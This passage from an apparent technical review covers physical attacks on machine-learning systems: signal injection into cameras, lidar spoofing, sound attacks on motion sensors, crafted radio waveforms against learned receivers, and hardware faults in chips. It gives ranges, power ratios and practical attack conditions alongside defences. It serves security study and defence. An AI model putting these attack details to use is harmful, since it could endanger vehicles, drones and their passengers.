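| YOLOv8 (nano) | 75.0% | 55.5% |
| YOLOv10 (nano) | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| YOLO11 (nano) | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| DETR | 74.5% | 70.2% |

The four nano models, which are the smallest of their family and the most likely to run on a cheap device, lost between 16 and 21 percentage points. The two larger detectors lost less than five. Size may explain the difference, but the larger detectors also have different designs, and the test cannot separate the two causes. The main harm was missed objects. False detections did not always increase, and the share of YOLOv8's detections that were correct rose from 73.6% to 81.0%.

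Zhang, Wang and colleagues think the signal acts directly on the sensor's pixels, but they have not established how. They also used an exposed cable in a laboratory, which is a much easier target than a camera inside a car.

### A false touch on a robot's finger

Other sensors besides cameras also send their readings straight to a trained model. In *Phantom Force*, Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026) attacked a robot's fingertip sensor that detects force through small changes in a magnetic field. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to tell apart known weights pressed onto the fingertip. They then held a radio-frequency probe less than one centimetre from the sensor.

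Without the attack, the model's precision (the share of its answers that are right) and recall (the share of cases it recognises) were both 95%. Under attack, both fell to zero. The measured force was on average 9.2 times the real force and often pointed in the wrong direction. The standard deviation of that ratio was 8.9, so the probe caused large errors but did not control them well. The readings had moved far outside the range of the training data, and a random forest cannot extrapolate.

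Kong and colleagues warn that a robot could crush what it is holding, but they tested this only in simulation. The simulated attack made the reading drop to almost zero while the gripper was holding an object with a force of 35 newtons. A controller would respond to such a low reading by squeezing harder. In the physical experiment, the reading was mostly far too high, which would lead a controller to let go. The evidence therefore better supports the risk of dropping the object, though nobody has yet shown either outcome on a real gripper.

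### Sound against motion sensors

Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes measure rotation. Those in phones, drones and cars contain a tiny mass on silicon springs, and the chip calculates motion from how the mass moves. Sound at the resonant frequency of the mass and springs also moves the mass. If the vibration is strong enough, the amplifier reaches its limits and may add a constant offset, or the converter may alias the vibration into a false slow movement.

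According to Xiao and colleagues, the longest demonstrated range for such an attack is 7.7 metres. The attacker must know the sensor's resonant frequency and usually needs a bulky audio amplifier. Radio waves rarely work on these chips, probably because their internal parts are only micrometres long and make poor antennas.

The effect of a false reading depends on how the device uses it. A drone's flight controller constantly compares measured motion with the target motion, and it responds too slowly to follow most false oscillations above about 5 Hz. A slower or constant error is more dangerous because the controller acts to correct it. A camera stabiliser that receives a false rotation reading turns the camera to compensate, which shakes a steady picture.

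Errors also accumulate when software calculates position from motion. A gyroscope that reads one degree per second too high puts the heading off by ten degrees after ten seconds. An accelerometer error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts the position off by five metres in the same time.

Sound can also cause an object detector to make mistakes by disturbing the motion sensor that steers the camera's stabiliser, which blurs the picture. One attack combined this with a printed patch that had no effect until the sound blurred the picture in the right way, so the attacker can leave the patch in public view and choose when it works.

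### False echoes in lidar

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and measures the time until its echo returns. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds comes from a surface 15 metres away. An attacker can shine similar pulses into the receiver, timed to look like echoes from an object that is not there. Pulses that overwrite or mask the true echoes can make a real object disappear. Xiao and colleagues exclude these attacks from their review because a lidar is meant to measure this kind of light, but the effect on the model is the same.

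The attacker needs few false points to fool a trained detector. A real car nearby returns a dense cloud of points, but researchers have found sparse clouds that detectors still classify as cars. These three-dimensional adversarial examples make up for the attacker's limited control over the laser.

Timing matters most when an attacker is trying to create a false object. If a lidar fires on a fixed schedule, the attacker can predict when each false echo should arrive. Newer units vary the firing times at random, and some add a fingerprint to each pulse and reject echoes without it. If the firing time varied by up to a microsecond, a false pulse sent on the old schedule could appear anywhere within a range of 150 metres, and the points would no longer form a car. Random timing should protect less against masking, which only requires stray light to drown out the echo.

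In a review of vehicle attacks that covers both generations, Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that stronger spoofing equipment has overcome some of the new protections. Placing a false object within five metres of a modern lidar with a robust detector is still difficult, because a close object needs many points and the attacker can usually spoof only a limited number within a narrow angle.

### Distance, power and aim

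Xiao and colleagues found that most electromagnetic attacks sent through the air had a demonstrated range of at most ten centimetres, and much of the equipment was expensive and heavy. In open space, doubling the distance requires four times the power. Moving an antenna from 5 centimetres to 5 metres would therefore require 10,000 times the power, or tens of kilowatts instead of a few watts. This is probably an underestimate, because the field weakens even faster very close to an antenna. A directional antenna would considerably reduce the power needed.

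Signals travel further along a cable than through the air, so an attacker who can reach a device's power line or charging cable can inject a disturbance from several metres away with little loss of strength. This makes a public charging point or a shared power supply a more practical place to attack from than the roadside.

An attacker also has little time to affect a camera on a moving vehicle. If the transmitter has a range of 30 centimetres, a passing camera is within range for at most 60 centimetres. A car at 50 km/h covers this in 0.04 seconds, about the length of one video frame. The attacker would have to attach the transmitter to the car or wait until the car stops.

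Lasers have a longer range but need accurate aim. Cheap handheld devices have dazzled cameras from more than ten metres away. But keeping the beam on a lens one centimetre wide at 25 metres requires an accuracy of about 0.02 degrees, and researchers have generally used tripods for long distances. Vibration, rain and fog make this harder.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe chains of events that could lead from an injected signal to a dangerous manoeuvre. These are four of them:

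| Injected signal | Wrong reading | What else has to be true | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulses that imitate a car | An object that is not there | The lidar outweighs the camera, and the false car is close and lasts for several frames | Sudden braking |
| Laser pulses that hide a car | A missing object | The lidar outweighs the camera, and the car stays hidden in nearly every frame | Collision |
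| Laser aimed at a camera near traffic lights | The wrong light | The attack continues for long enough at the right junction | Driving through a red light |
| Sound aimed at a motion sensor | False acceleration or rotation | The motion sensor outweighs the other sensors, and the traffic situation is unfavourable | Collision |

Two experts drew up each chain by hand from published attacks, so the table shows possible outcomes rather than recorded road incidents. The electromagnetic attacks on cameras described above were reported to cause wrong detections, and the test on the robot's finger ended in a wrong classification. Sound attacks on stabilisers have gone further and caused physical movement. In these devices, the sensor reading goes directly to a motor controller, with no other sensor or planning software in between.

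Longer chains can also help the attacker. A false car 30 metres ahead may be too far away to make the real car brake. But if the attacker moves it towards the lane, the software that predicts other vehicles' paths may predict a collision, causing the real car to brake early. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this more feasible than placing a false object directly in front of the car. However, the attacker must sustain the deception over many frames, and one study of prediction errors found six frames in a row much harder than one.

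Simplified test systems may exaggerate such effects. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths the measured paths of objects and may not predict the path of a slow one. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could succeed against a researcher's prediction model but have no effect on Apollo.

### Shielding, filtering and random timing

The oldest defences keep unwanted energy out. Metal shielding blocks radio waves, foam or a different housing weakens sound, and better filters and amplifiers remove more of what gets through. These measures also reduce accidental interference, so a manufacturer has a reason to pay for them even if nobody attacks the product. But they can't close the openings that cameras need for light and microphones need for air, and stronger filtering can remove part of the real signal.

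A device can pass the usual tests for electromagnetic compatibility and still be vulnerable to injected signals. The tests cover limited frequency ranges and check for ordinary interference, while an attacker can search for the frequency at which a particular cable responds. Ren and colleagues found that commercial CCD cameras were vulnerable despite their protection against interference.

Sampling at random times stops the attacker from controlling aliasing. In the earlier example, the sensor could delay each reading by a random amount of up to 0.2 milliseconds, one full cycle of the 5,003 Hz vibration. Each reading would then measure the vibration at a random point in its cycle, and the smooth 3 Hz wave would become noise. A real 3 Hz movement completes less than a thousandth of a cycle in that time, so its reading would hardly change. Xiao and colleagues rate randomisation as cheap to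 install and maintain. The injected energy remains, though, and a strong attack could still make the sensor useless.

A challenge signal tests whether a reading really comes from the sensor. The device changes the sensor's operation in a secret pattern and checks that the readings follow it. A lidar could skip some of its pulses at random, and any echo that arrives after a skipped pulse must be false. If it skips half of them, an attacker who has to guess when to send a false echo has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The method is weaker against equipment fast enough to detect each real pulse and respond to it, and skipping pulses also reduces the number of measurements.

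### Watching the pixels that should be black

A newer defence for cameras uses covered pixels that many image sensors already have at the edge. No light reaches these pixels, so the camera uses their readings as its reference for black. The readings should stay almost constant whatever the scene, but an injected signal disturbs them along with the rest of the row.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, describe a detector that measures how much these values vary within a frame and raises an alarm when the variation exceeds a fixed threshold. They tested four CMOS sensors and varied the frequency, power, duration, distance and angle of the attack. The area under the curve, which is the probability that an attacked frame scores higher than a normal one, was between 0.980 and 0.996. With the threshold set to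 make the rates of missed attacks and false alarms equal, both were between 0.9% and 4.2%, depending on the sensor.

The detector checks a frame in 0.135 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, whereas a neural network that did the same job almost perfectly needed 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. With only 1% of the rows, the detector still achieved an area under the curve of more than 0.98. It also reacted to attacks so weak that the coloured stripes were barely visible. At 20 centimetres, the attack no longer had a visible effect, and the black pixels looked normal too.

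These results should be treated with some caution. Commercial sensors do not usually give users access to their black pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels with opaque material. The covered pixels have the same structure as real black pixels, but the real ones lie at the edge of the chip. The researchers also tuned the threshold separately for each sensor to the point of equal error, whereas a device in use would have to keep one threshold as conditions change.

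At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 2.7% means nearly 50 false alarms a minute. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest a majority vote over several frames, which would remove most isolated errors. They also calculate that an attack has only about a 10⁻⁴⁷ chance of going unnoticed for 30 frames, but this assumes that each frame is an independent trial. An attacker who finds a signal just below the threshold may escape detection in every frame, so the calculation is of little use for judging adaptive attacks. The better argument for the detector is that a signal this weak may not change the picture enough to matter, but this still needs testing against an attacker who optimises the signal for a particular model.

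The detector needs a separate test on CCD cameras, where the attacker can control individual pixels and might be able to pause the signal whenever a black pixel is read out. It has not been shown to catch these attacks, which are the most precise. An alarm also does not restore the picture, so the device still needs a safe way to continue without its camera.

### Comparing sensors

A car can check its camera, lidar and radar against each other. This is called sensor fusion, and it makes most attacks on a single sensor much harder. The same idea works for several sensors of one type if they have different weaknesses. Some drone controllers carry motion sensors with different resonant frequencies, so a single tone is unlikely to disturb all of them. A simple sensor can be paired with a dummy that picks up radio interference but does not respond to the quantity being measured. This is impractical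 for a camera because the dummy would have to match millions of pixels.

Xiao and colleagues put redundancy at the top of their scale for installation cost, maintenance and inconvenience to the user. It also fails when the sensors share something the attacker can reach, such as a power line, because a disturbance there affects every sensor connected to it.

Fusion can fail even when only one sensor is under attack, because it gives more weight to sensors with lower estimated uncertainty. Suppose a car estimates its position from satellite signals with an uncertainty of 1 metre and from lidar with an uncertainty of 0.1 metres. A common method weights each estimate by one over the square of its uncertainty, so the lidar estimate gets 100 times the weight. A satellite position falsified by 10 metres then shifts the result by only 0.1 metres. If the lidar's uncertainty rises to 3 metres, perhaps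 on an open road with few landmarks, the satellite position gets 90% of the weight and the same false position shifts the result by 9 metres.

A sudden jump of this size might trigger an alarm, so an attacker would start with a small error and increase it slowly. Researchers have used this weakness to push an automated car's estimated position off the road, waiting for moments when the lidar and motion-sensor readings were uncertain and the satellite position had the most influence on the estimate. A similar attack on the software that calculates a drone's tilt only had to deceive the sensor with the most influence on the result.

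Combining camera and lidar data also depends on shared timing. Using recorded driving data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the lidar readings by one second before combining them with the camera images. The detector then missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. They added the delay in software, so the test shows the detector's sensitivity to delay but not that an attacker could cause one from outside.

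There is little evidence on how well sensor fusion resists attacks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which researchers had tested against a system with sensor fusion. The other 55 show that a sensor or its model can fail, but provide little evidence of how often the whole vehicle would fail.

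## Interference and hostile transmissions against learned radio receivers

Shielding can protect a camera or motion sensor from injected radio waves, but a radio receiver has to let them in. An attacker therefore needs only a transmitter on the right frequency with enough power to reach the antenna.

### What learned components do in radios

A transmitter sends data by changing the strength or phase (the position within the wave's cycle) of a radio wave, using a scheme called a modulation. BPSK, one of the simplest, sends one bit at a time using two opposite phases, while QPSK sends two bits at a time using four phases. The receiver records the wave as a series of complex samples, which are pairs of numbers that give its strength and phase.

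Some learned components only receive signals. A modulation classifier identifies the modulation scheme an unknown transmitter is using. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, list signals intelligence and spectrum sharing as uses. In spectrum sharing, a radio looks for frequencies that the licensed users have left free. A fingerprint classifier recognises an individual transmitter by tiny flaws in its oscillator, amplifier and other parts. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, describe this as a lightweight way to check the identity of small wireless devices.

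Other learned components help receive the data. Walls, vehicles and other objects reflect the signal, so the receiver must estimate how the path, or channel, has changed it. To help with this, the transmitter sends pilots, which are symbols the receiver already knows. A neural receiver replaces several conventional stages with one network that estimates the channel, corrects for it and outputs a confidence value for each bit. Mobile networks may also use learned components to report channel measurements. According to *FM-Receiver* (2026), studies for Releases 18 and 19 of the mobile standards found gains from using AI to compress these reports, manage antenna beams and locate devices.

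### The received signal

For a signal that occupies a narrow band, the receiver gets

r = h₁x + h₂δ + n

Here x is the wanted signal, δ is the attacker's signal and n is noise. The complex numbers h₁ and h₂ describe how each transmitter's channel to the receiver weakens its signal and shifts its phase. Wideband systems split the band into many narrow subcarriers, each with its own values of h₁ and h₂. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of equation with extra terms for other attackers.

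With ordinary interference, δ comes from equipment whose owner means no harm. A jammer interferes on purpose, but its waveform need not depend on the model. *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a study of neural receivers for drones, tests three common types of jamming: a steady tone, barrage jamming across the whole band, and partial-band jamming. For a crafted perturbation, the attacker computes the waveform from a model, usually by following its gradient.

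Researchers usually limit the strength of a radio attack by its perturbation-to-signal ratio, which is the power of the perturbation δ divided by the power of the signal x, expressed in decibels. At −10 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power, at −20 dB a hundredth and at −30 dB a thousandth.

A modulation classifier that reads 128 complex samples has 256 input values. By the √n rule of Fawzi and colleagues, random noise would need about 16 times the amplitude of the smallest effective perturbation, or 256 times the power (24 dB). This is the largest advantage over random noise that an attacker could expect, and it assumes complete control over the model's input.

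### The first attacks on modulation classifiers

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked a small neural network trained on RML2016.10a, a public set of 220,000 synthetic signals with 11 types of modulation. When they designed a separate perturbation for each signal, the network misclassified every signal, even with perturbations no stronger than the background noise.

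Sadeghi and Larsson also designed universal perturbations, single waveforms that work on many signals. At −10 dB, such a waveform halved the network's accuracy and did much more damage than Gaussian noise of the same power. A version computed on a different network and shifted randomly in time was nearly as effective. However, they added the perturbations directly to the classifier's input, with no channel in between.

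Flowers and colleagues objected that this assumes an attacker who has already broken into the receiver's signal processing. In their own test with direct access, a one-step gradient attack at −10 dB made a similar network less accurate than random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more, or about six times the power, to do the same. That advantage is well short of 24 dB, partly because a single gradient step uses the power inefficiently. Networks with longer inputs were more accurate without an attack but more vulnerable to strong perturbations. Above about −15 dB, the network that read 512 samples became the least accurate of the three they compared, and the one that read 128 became the most accurate.

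In the second scenario, a transmitter perturbs its own signal to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper, but the perturbation also reaches the intended receiver. A BPSK transmitter using a −8 dB perturbation needed about 2 dB more power to keep its error rate unchanged. With 16-QAM, which packs four bits into each symbol, a −4 dB perturbation corrupted about 16% of the bits even without noise. At that level, the perturbation would often harm the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper.

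### Why the attack weakens over the air

An outside attacker transmits a perturbation δ, but the channel changes it to h₂δ before it reaches the model. If the channel turns the phase by an angle φ that the attacker did not expect, the perturbation's first-order effect on the model's score is multiplied by cos φ. An error of 60 degrees halves the effect, and 90 degrees removes it. At 180 degrees, the perturbation pushes the model towards the right answer. At 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency, the wavelength is 8.6 centimetres, so lengthening the path by 4.3 centimetres reverses the phase.

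Reflections make this worse because they rotate the phase of each subcarrier by a different amount. If the attacker knows none of these phase angles, the contributions from the subcarriers mostly cancel out, and the crafted signal is no more effective than noise.

A timing error also shifts the phase of each subcarrier by a different amount. On a signal 2 MHz wide, an error of half a microsecond puts the two edges of the band a full cycle apart. A frequency error makes the phase drift over time. If the attacker's oscillator is off by 100 Hz, a perturbation that starts perfectly aligned will have the opposite phase after five milliseconds.

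Flowers and colleagues measured some of these effects in simulation. With a −12 dB perturbation, moving the classifier's time window by four samples raised its accuracy by 20%. A frequency error of 0.1% of the sampling rate raised it by about 10%. Their transmitter was perturbing its own signal, so the signal x and the perturbation δ shared a channel and stayed aligned. A separate attacker would also have to account for a different channel and align δ with x.

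Attackers can design a waveform that works across many simulated channels and time shifts, much as they design printed patches to work from many viewing angles. Universal perturbations already tolerate time shifts, but they need more power than perturbations made for one signal. Attackers can also measure the channel. The white-box attacker in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) knows the channel h₂ exactly, which would be difficult for a real attacker near a moving receiver.

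### Identifying a transmitter

Ma and colleagues recorded ten commercial transmitters that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system, from two metres away and trained networks to tell them apart. A PGD perturbation at −30 dB reduced one network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, while Gaussian noise of the same power had hardly any effect. Making every device look like one chosen device took more power. At −25 dB, 71.6% of the packets passed as the chosen transmitter's, and at −5 dB almost all did.

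A universal perturbation computed using different transmitters, a different network and data from other days still caused 81.7% of packets to be misidentified. With ten devices, a universal perturbation cannot raise the error rate much above 90%, because at high power the network assigns every packet to one device and is right about that device's own packets.

Ma and colleagues, however, added the perturbations to a processed spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's strength varies with time and frequency, rather than sending them over the air. The spectrogram of two signals received together is not generally the sum of their separate spectrograms, so an attacker would have to find a radio waveform that produces the desired change. The result shows that the classifier is fragile, but not that someone could use a transmitter to impersonate a device.

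### Neural receivers in simulated 5G networks

A neural receiver usually passes its output to an error-correcting decoder, which makes attacks harder to evaluate. The decoder exchanges confidence values between connected bits over several rounds until they agree. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) found that ordinary gradient attacks through a ten-round decoder did little better than Gaussian noise. The cause was gradient masking, as in the quantised models. When the confidence values are already high, the decoder's formula becomes almost flat, and each round shrinks the gradient by a factor of 10 to 100.

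They therefore aimed the attack at the confidence values before the decoder, which avoided the flat region and made the perturbations much more effective. The table shows the share of data blocks that two neural receivers lost when the researchers designed the perturbation on some channels and tested it on others.

| Perturbation power relative to the signal | NeuralReceiver (4.86 million parameters) | Reduced DeepRx (0.64 million parameters) |
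|---|---|---|
| −12 dB (6%) | 23% | 3% |
| −8 dB (16%) | 63% | 29% |
| −4 dB (40%) | 76% | 72% |

Gaussian noise at −8 dB and below caused no noticeable increase in lost blocks. NeuralReceiver lost half its blocks when the noise reached −1.5 dB, whereas the crafted signal caused the same loss at −10 dB. In open space, an attacker with the same transmit power as the phone could cause this loss with the crafted signal from about 3.2 times the phone's distance to the receiver, but with noise from only 1.2 times that distance.

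These figures are for an attacker who can place the perturbation directly at the antennas with perfect timing, which amounts to setting h₂ to 1 in the received-signal equation. Saini and colleagues say that their results show a weakness in the model and do not amount to a workable attack over the air.

The successful perturbations concentrated their power on the pilots, and jamming the pilots can harm a conventional receiver too. Some of their advantage over noise may therefore come from their timing rather than from exploiting the neural network. A fairer comparison would include noise sent only during the pilots.

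### Corrupting a channel report

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, modelled the attacker's channel as well. In their system, a phone estimates the channel from the base station's pilots. A neural encoder compresses the estimate to a small number of bits, and a decoder at the base station reconstructs it so the station can steer its beam. The attacker transmits during the pilots, which corrupts the phone's estimate. Error checks on the phone's report do not help, because the report itself arrives intact.

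The attacker trains a waveform generator on the statistics of the channels and does not need to know their current state. In the simulations, the attacker knows the pilots, the phone's channel estimator and the weights of the encoder and decoder. When its transmit energy was 4 dB below that of the pilots and its direct path to the phone was ten times as strong as the reflections, the error in the reconstructed channel was 121% of the channel's own energy (0.84 dB). A base station that assumed a channel of zero would have a 100% error. Gaussian interference with the same transmit energy caused a 9% error.

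The attack signal's energy of −4 dB is 40% of the base station's pilot energy, so the signal is not faint. The attack also relies on a predictable direct path. Even so, it is stronger evidence of a practical threat than the neural-receiver results, because the crafted waveform still works after passing through a channel the attacker has not measured.

### Tests with real radios

There is much less evidence from real transmissions. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested in advance the effect of noise added to the signal after the perturbation, and found that it could make the attack ineffective. *SATversary* (2025), which studies attacks on satellite fingerprinting, sent signals between two real radios through cables and a channel emulator, a machine that imitates fading. The radios shared a clock, so their frequencies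 could not drift apart as an outside attacker's would. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) built a small 4G and 5G network with a jammer that interferes with a phone's uplink over the air. Researchers could use a similar set-up to test neural receivers.

Neural receivers already work over the air. *Knowledge Graph-Based approach for Sustainable 6G End-to-End System Design* (2025) reports indoor measurements with a version of DeepRx that needs no pilots for channel estimation. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) describes a Wi-Fi receiver that adapts to changing conditions within milliseconds. Both experiments measured performance rather than resistance to attack, and nobody appears to have published an over-the-air test of a crafted signal against a complete neural receiver.

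If a receiver keeps learning, an attacker can also corrupt the data it learns from. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024) describes an attack that adds perturbations to the receiver's training pilots without knowledge of the target model. A bad input can then damage the receiver's later decisions as well as the current one.

### Training for hostile signals

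Adversarial training can include the channel as well as the attack. Zhai and colleagues alternated between improving the waveform generator and retraining the encoder and decoder on corrupted pilots. They then ran a proper adaptive test by optimising new attacks against the finished system. The training roughly halved the reconstruction error, reducing it by 2.40 to 3.79 dB across six channel conditions. In the example above, even the largest reduction would leave an error of about 51%, more than five times the error caused by Gaussian interference.

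Each system was also trained for the channel conditions it would face, but a real phone moves between many different conditions. The defence trades off accurate reconstruction against good beam steering. Adversarial training made image models less accurate on ordinary inputs, so developers should measure the same loss of accuracy here before deploying it.

For ordinary jamming, *Ultra-CAN* recommends retraining with jammed examples instead of adding hardware. It also examines frequency hopping, in which the transmitter keeps changing frequency. If the jammer covers only a quarter of the transmission, hopping gives an advantage of about 6 dB. Hopping should work against any jamming waveform, as long as the transmitter changes frequency before the jammer can follow.

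### Detecting odd inputs

A classifier can reject an input that does not fit any known class well enough. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) combines such a rejection rule with noisy training data and softened labels, and reports higher accuracy under attack than an undefended network. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) uses rejection against universal perturbations. In normal use, the rule also rejects some genuine signals, especially weak ones, and a stricter threshold rejects more of them.

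Another method adds a little noise to the input and checks whether the classification changes, since a crafted perturbation may be easy to disrupt. Flowers and colleagues found this sensitivity in individual BPSK and QPSK examples but not in those for 8PSK and 16-QAM. They also suggest classifying several time-shifted versions of each signal, though the extra computation would reduce how much spectrum a small device can monitor in real time.

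An adaptive attacker would try to avoid the detector as well as fool the classifier. Jiang and colleagues simulated such an attack by training their signal generator against a second network that classified signals as attacked or clean. They also adjusted the power of several attackers so that stray interference would not reveal them. The resulting attacks were harder to detect than the alternatives tested, but the simulation assumed synchronised attackers with detailed information. Testing a detector only against standard gradient attacks does not show whether it can detect adaptive ones.

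### Falling back to a classical receiver

A device could keep a conventional receiver and switch to it when the neural one fails. Mobile data blocks already carry a checksum, so a failed check could trigger a second attempt with the conventional receiver. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* ran a neural and a classical Wi-Fi receiver side by side on the same signals, which shows the arrangement is feasible. Nobody appears to have tested this fallback under attack.

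When the transmission format stays the same, the fallback causes little loss of reception quality because, according to Saini and colleagues, neural receivers perform about as well as conventional ones. But the device needs extra computing capacity and may take longer to recover a failed block.

Falling back to a conventional receiver is harder if the network has removed pilots to make room for more data. *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* (2026) describes a range of designs, from a neural receiver that uses the same pilots as any other phone to one designed to work with fewer. A conventional receiver cannot simply take over from the latter, because it lacks the pilots it needs. Keeping those pilots preserves the fallback but gives up part of the gain in data rate.

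A conventional receiver is still vulnerable to jamming. If it has several antennas, a signal from one place reaches them with a particular pattern of strengths and phases. The receiver can estimate this pattern for the attacker's signal and subtract much of that signal, whether it is noise or a crafted waveform. This also removes any part of the wanted signal that arrives with the same pattern, so it works poorly when the attacker and the legitimate transmitter lie in nearly the same direction.

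## Random faults and analogue noise in the computing hardware

Errors in the chip that runs a model can make a device give the wrong answer even when its camera or receiver delivers a clean signal. These errors are rare in digital chips, but small ones occur in every calculation on analogue chips, which researchers are developing to save energy.

### Where digital faults come from

Neutrons from cosmic rays, and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging, leave a trail of electric charge in the silicon. If enough charge collects in a memory cell, the stored bit flips. The cell works normally again once the device writes a new value to it, so engineers call this a soft error.

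Other faults come from timing. A logic circuit has to finish each step before the next clock tick, and it slows down when the supply voltage falls. Lee and colleagues note that a dip in the supply can therefore make the circuit finish too late, so the chip stores a result that is not yet final. Transistors also slow down as they age, which uses up the safety margin the designer allowed. Running a chip at low voltage to save energy reduces the same margin from the start.

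A part with a slight manufacturing defect can pass the factory tests and fail later, perhaps only when it is hot or heavily loaded. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, name such hidden defects as the usual cause of wrong results in large training runs. Unlike a soft error, which happens once, a defective circuit can keep producing wrong results until somebody replaces it.

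### One flipped bit on its way through a network

Suppose the sign reader stores a weight of 0.20 as the 8-bit integer 20, in steps of 0.01. Flipping the lowest bit gives 21, or 0.21, which hardly matters. Flipping the bit worth 64 gives 0.84, and flipping the sign bit gives −1.08. No single flip can change the weight by more than 1.28. *The Weight of a Bit* contrasts this bounded format with 32-bit floating point, where some bits hold an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.20 into about 7 × 10³⁷.

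With an input activation of 0.5, the flip from 0.20 to 0.84 raises the unit's sum by 0.32. If the sum was −0.9, it becomes −0.58, and the error disappears because the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, outputs zero in both cases. If the sum was −0.1, the unit now outputs 0.22 instead of zero, and the error continues to the next layer.

That layer may be a pooling layer, which shrinks the picture by keeping only the largest of, say, four neighbouring values. If one of the neighbours is 0.9, the layer drops the false 0.22. If the false value survives and "stop" leads the next class by 8.1 to 5.3, the error must still close that 2.8 gap before the sign reader gives a different answer.

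ReLU and max pooling mostly remove values that are too low and let through values that are too high, so large positive errors are the most dangerous. In floating point, such an error can exceed the format's range and become infinity, and further arithmetic can turn the infinity into NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result. Almost every later addition or multiplication that uses a NaN also produces NaN.

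Errors also spread across a layer's output. Image networks mostly consist of convolutional layers, which slide the same small grids of weights across the whole picture, so one wrong weight in a layer whose output measures 32 by 32 affects up to 1,024 values. One wrong activation affects fewer values at first. If each layer has 64 grids measuring 3 by 3, it affects 576 values in the next layer and 1,600 in the one after that, although most of these changes are small.

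Radiation tests on real chips show both effects. *The Weight of a Bit* summarises a test by Libano and colleagues, who ran a small digit-reading network on an FPGA, once with 32-bit floating-point weights and once with 1-bit weights. The 1-bit version produced 39% fewer wrong outputs, but the share of those errors that changed the recognised digit was about 12% higher. If both figures are relative, the 1-bit network misread digits about a third less often.

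### Silent errors in large fleets

Memory in data centres usually has an error-correcting code, which uses extra stored bits to detect or repair wrong ones, but this code does not check arithmetic. If a multiplier gives a wrong product and the error goes undetected, the result is silent data corruption. Google engineers reported in 2021 finding a few processor cores with this problem per several thousand machines.

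Training runs for large language models give more recent rates because they keep thousands of chips busy for months. Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure is equivalent to about one interruption per 400 years on a single GPU. At that rate, a million devices in constant use would have about 2,500 interruptions a year, though a microcontroller has far fewer transistors that can fail. Meta's count excludes any corruption that nobody noticed.

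To study the effects of such errors, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because they failed its tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and ran identical training on both. Because they had set up the software so that any two healthy servers produced exactly the same numbers, every difference within a pair was due to a hardware error.

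Error rates varied widely between servers. On the worst, 2.9% of the output values from one type of layer were wrong. On another, fewer than one value in 10¹³ was wrong, and three showed no errors in this test. Some wrong values were more than 100 times too large, but the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

These frequencies are probably too low, because the constant comparison slowed the servers down and a less busy server made fewer errors. One server rarely failed when the researchers compared results after every layer, but produced a wrong gradient at every training step when they compared less often.

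When the researchers trained a model from scratch, the loss on all the faulty servers looked identical to that on the healthy one, but the weights slowly drifted away from the correct ones. They drifted at a similar speed on most servers, regardless of how often the servers made errors. Apparently a tiny disturbance was enough to change the course of training, which is not necessarily harmful, since reordering the training data does the same. On a reading-comprehension test, models fine-tuned on most of the faulty servers either gave the same answers as the healthy server's model or disagreed with it on about 4% to 6% of them. A model fine-tuned on reordered data disagreed on 6.7%.

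The exception was one server where the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning. Its finished model got 0% of this test right, compared with 90.8% for the healthy server's model. On other servers, similar jumps happened earlier in the run, and the models had time to recover. *TrainSDC* (2026) also reports that some errors fade as training proceeds while others bias later updates, and that the errors with the largest immediate effect are not always the most harmful.

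Real training runs average gradients across thousands of machines, which dilutes an ordinary error from one of them, but an infinite or undefined value survives the averaging. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a warning from ByteDance that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update for every machine. A company that ships a small model should be able to catch a ruined one by testing before release, but a slightly worse model is harder to notice, and every device that receives a copy will have the same flaw.

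### Computing with currents

Compute-in-memory hardware avoids moving weights between the memory and the processor, which takes much of the energy in a digital accelerator. It stores each weight as a conductance G, a measure of how easily current flows through a tiny device, and applies the input activations as voltages V to the rows of a grid of such devices. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current of G·V. The currents in a column flow into the same wire and add up:

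I_j = Σ_i G_ij·V_i

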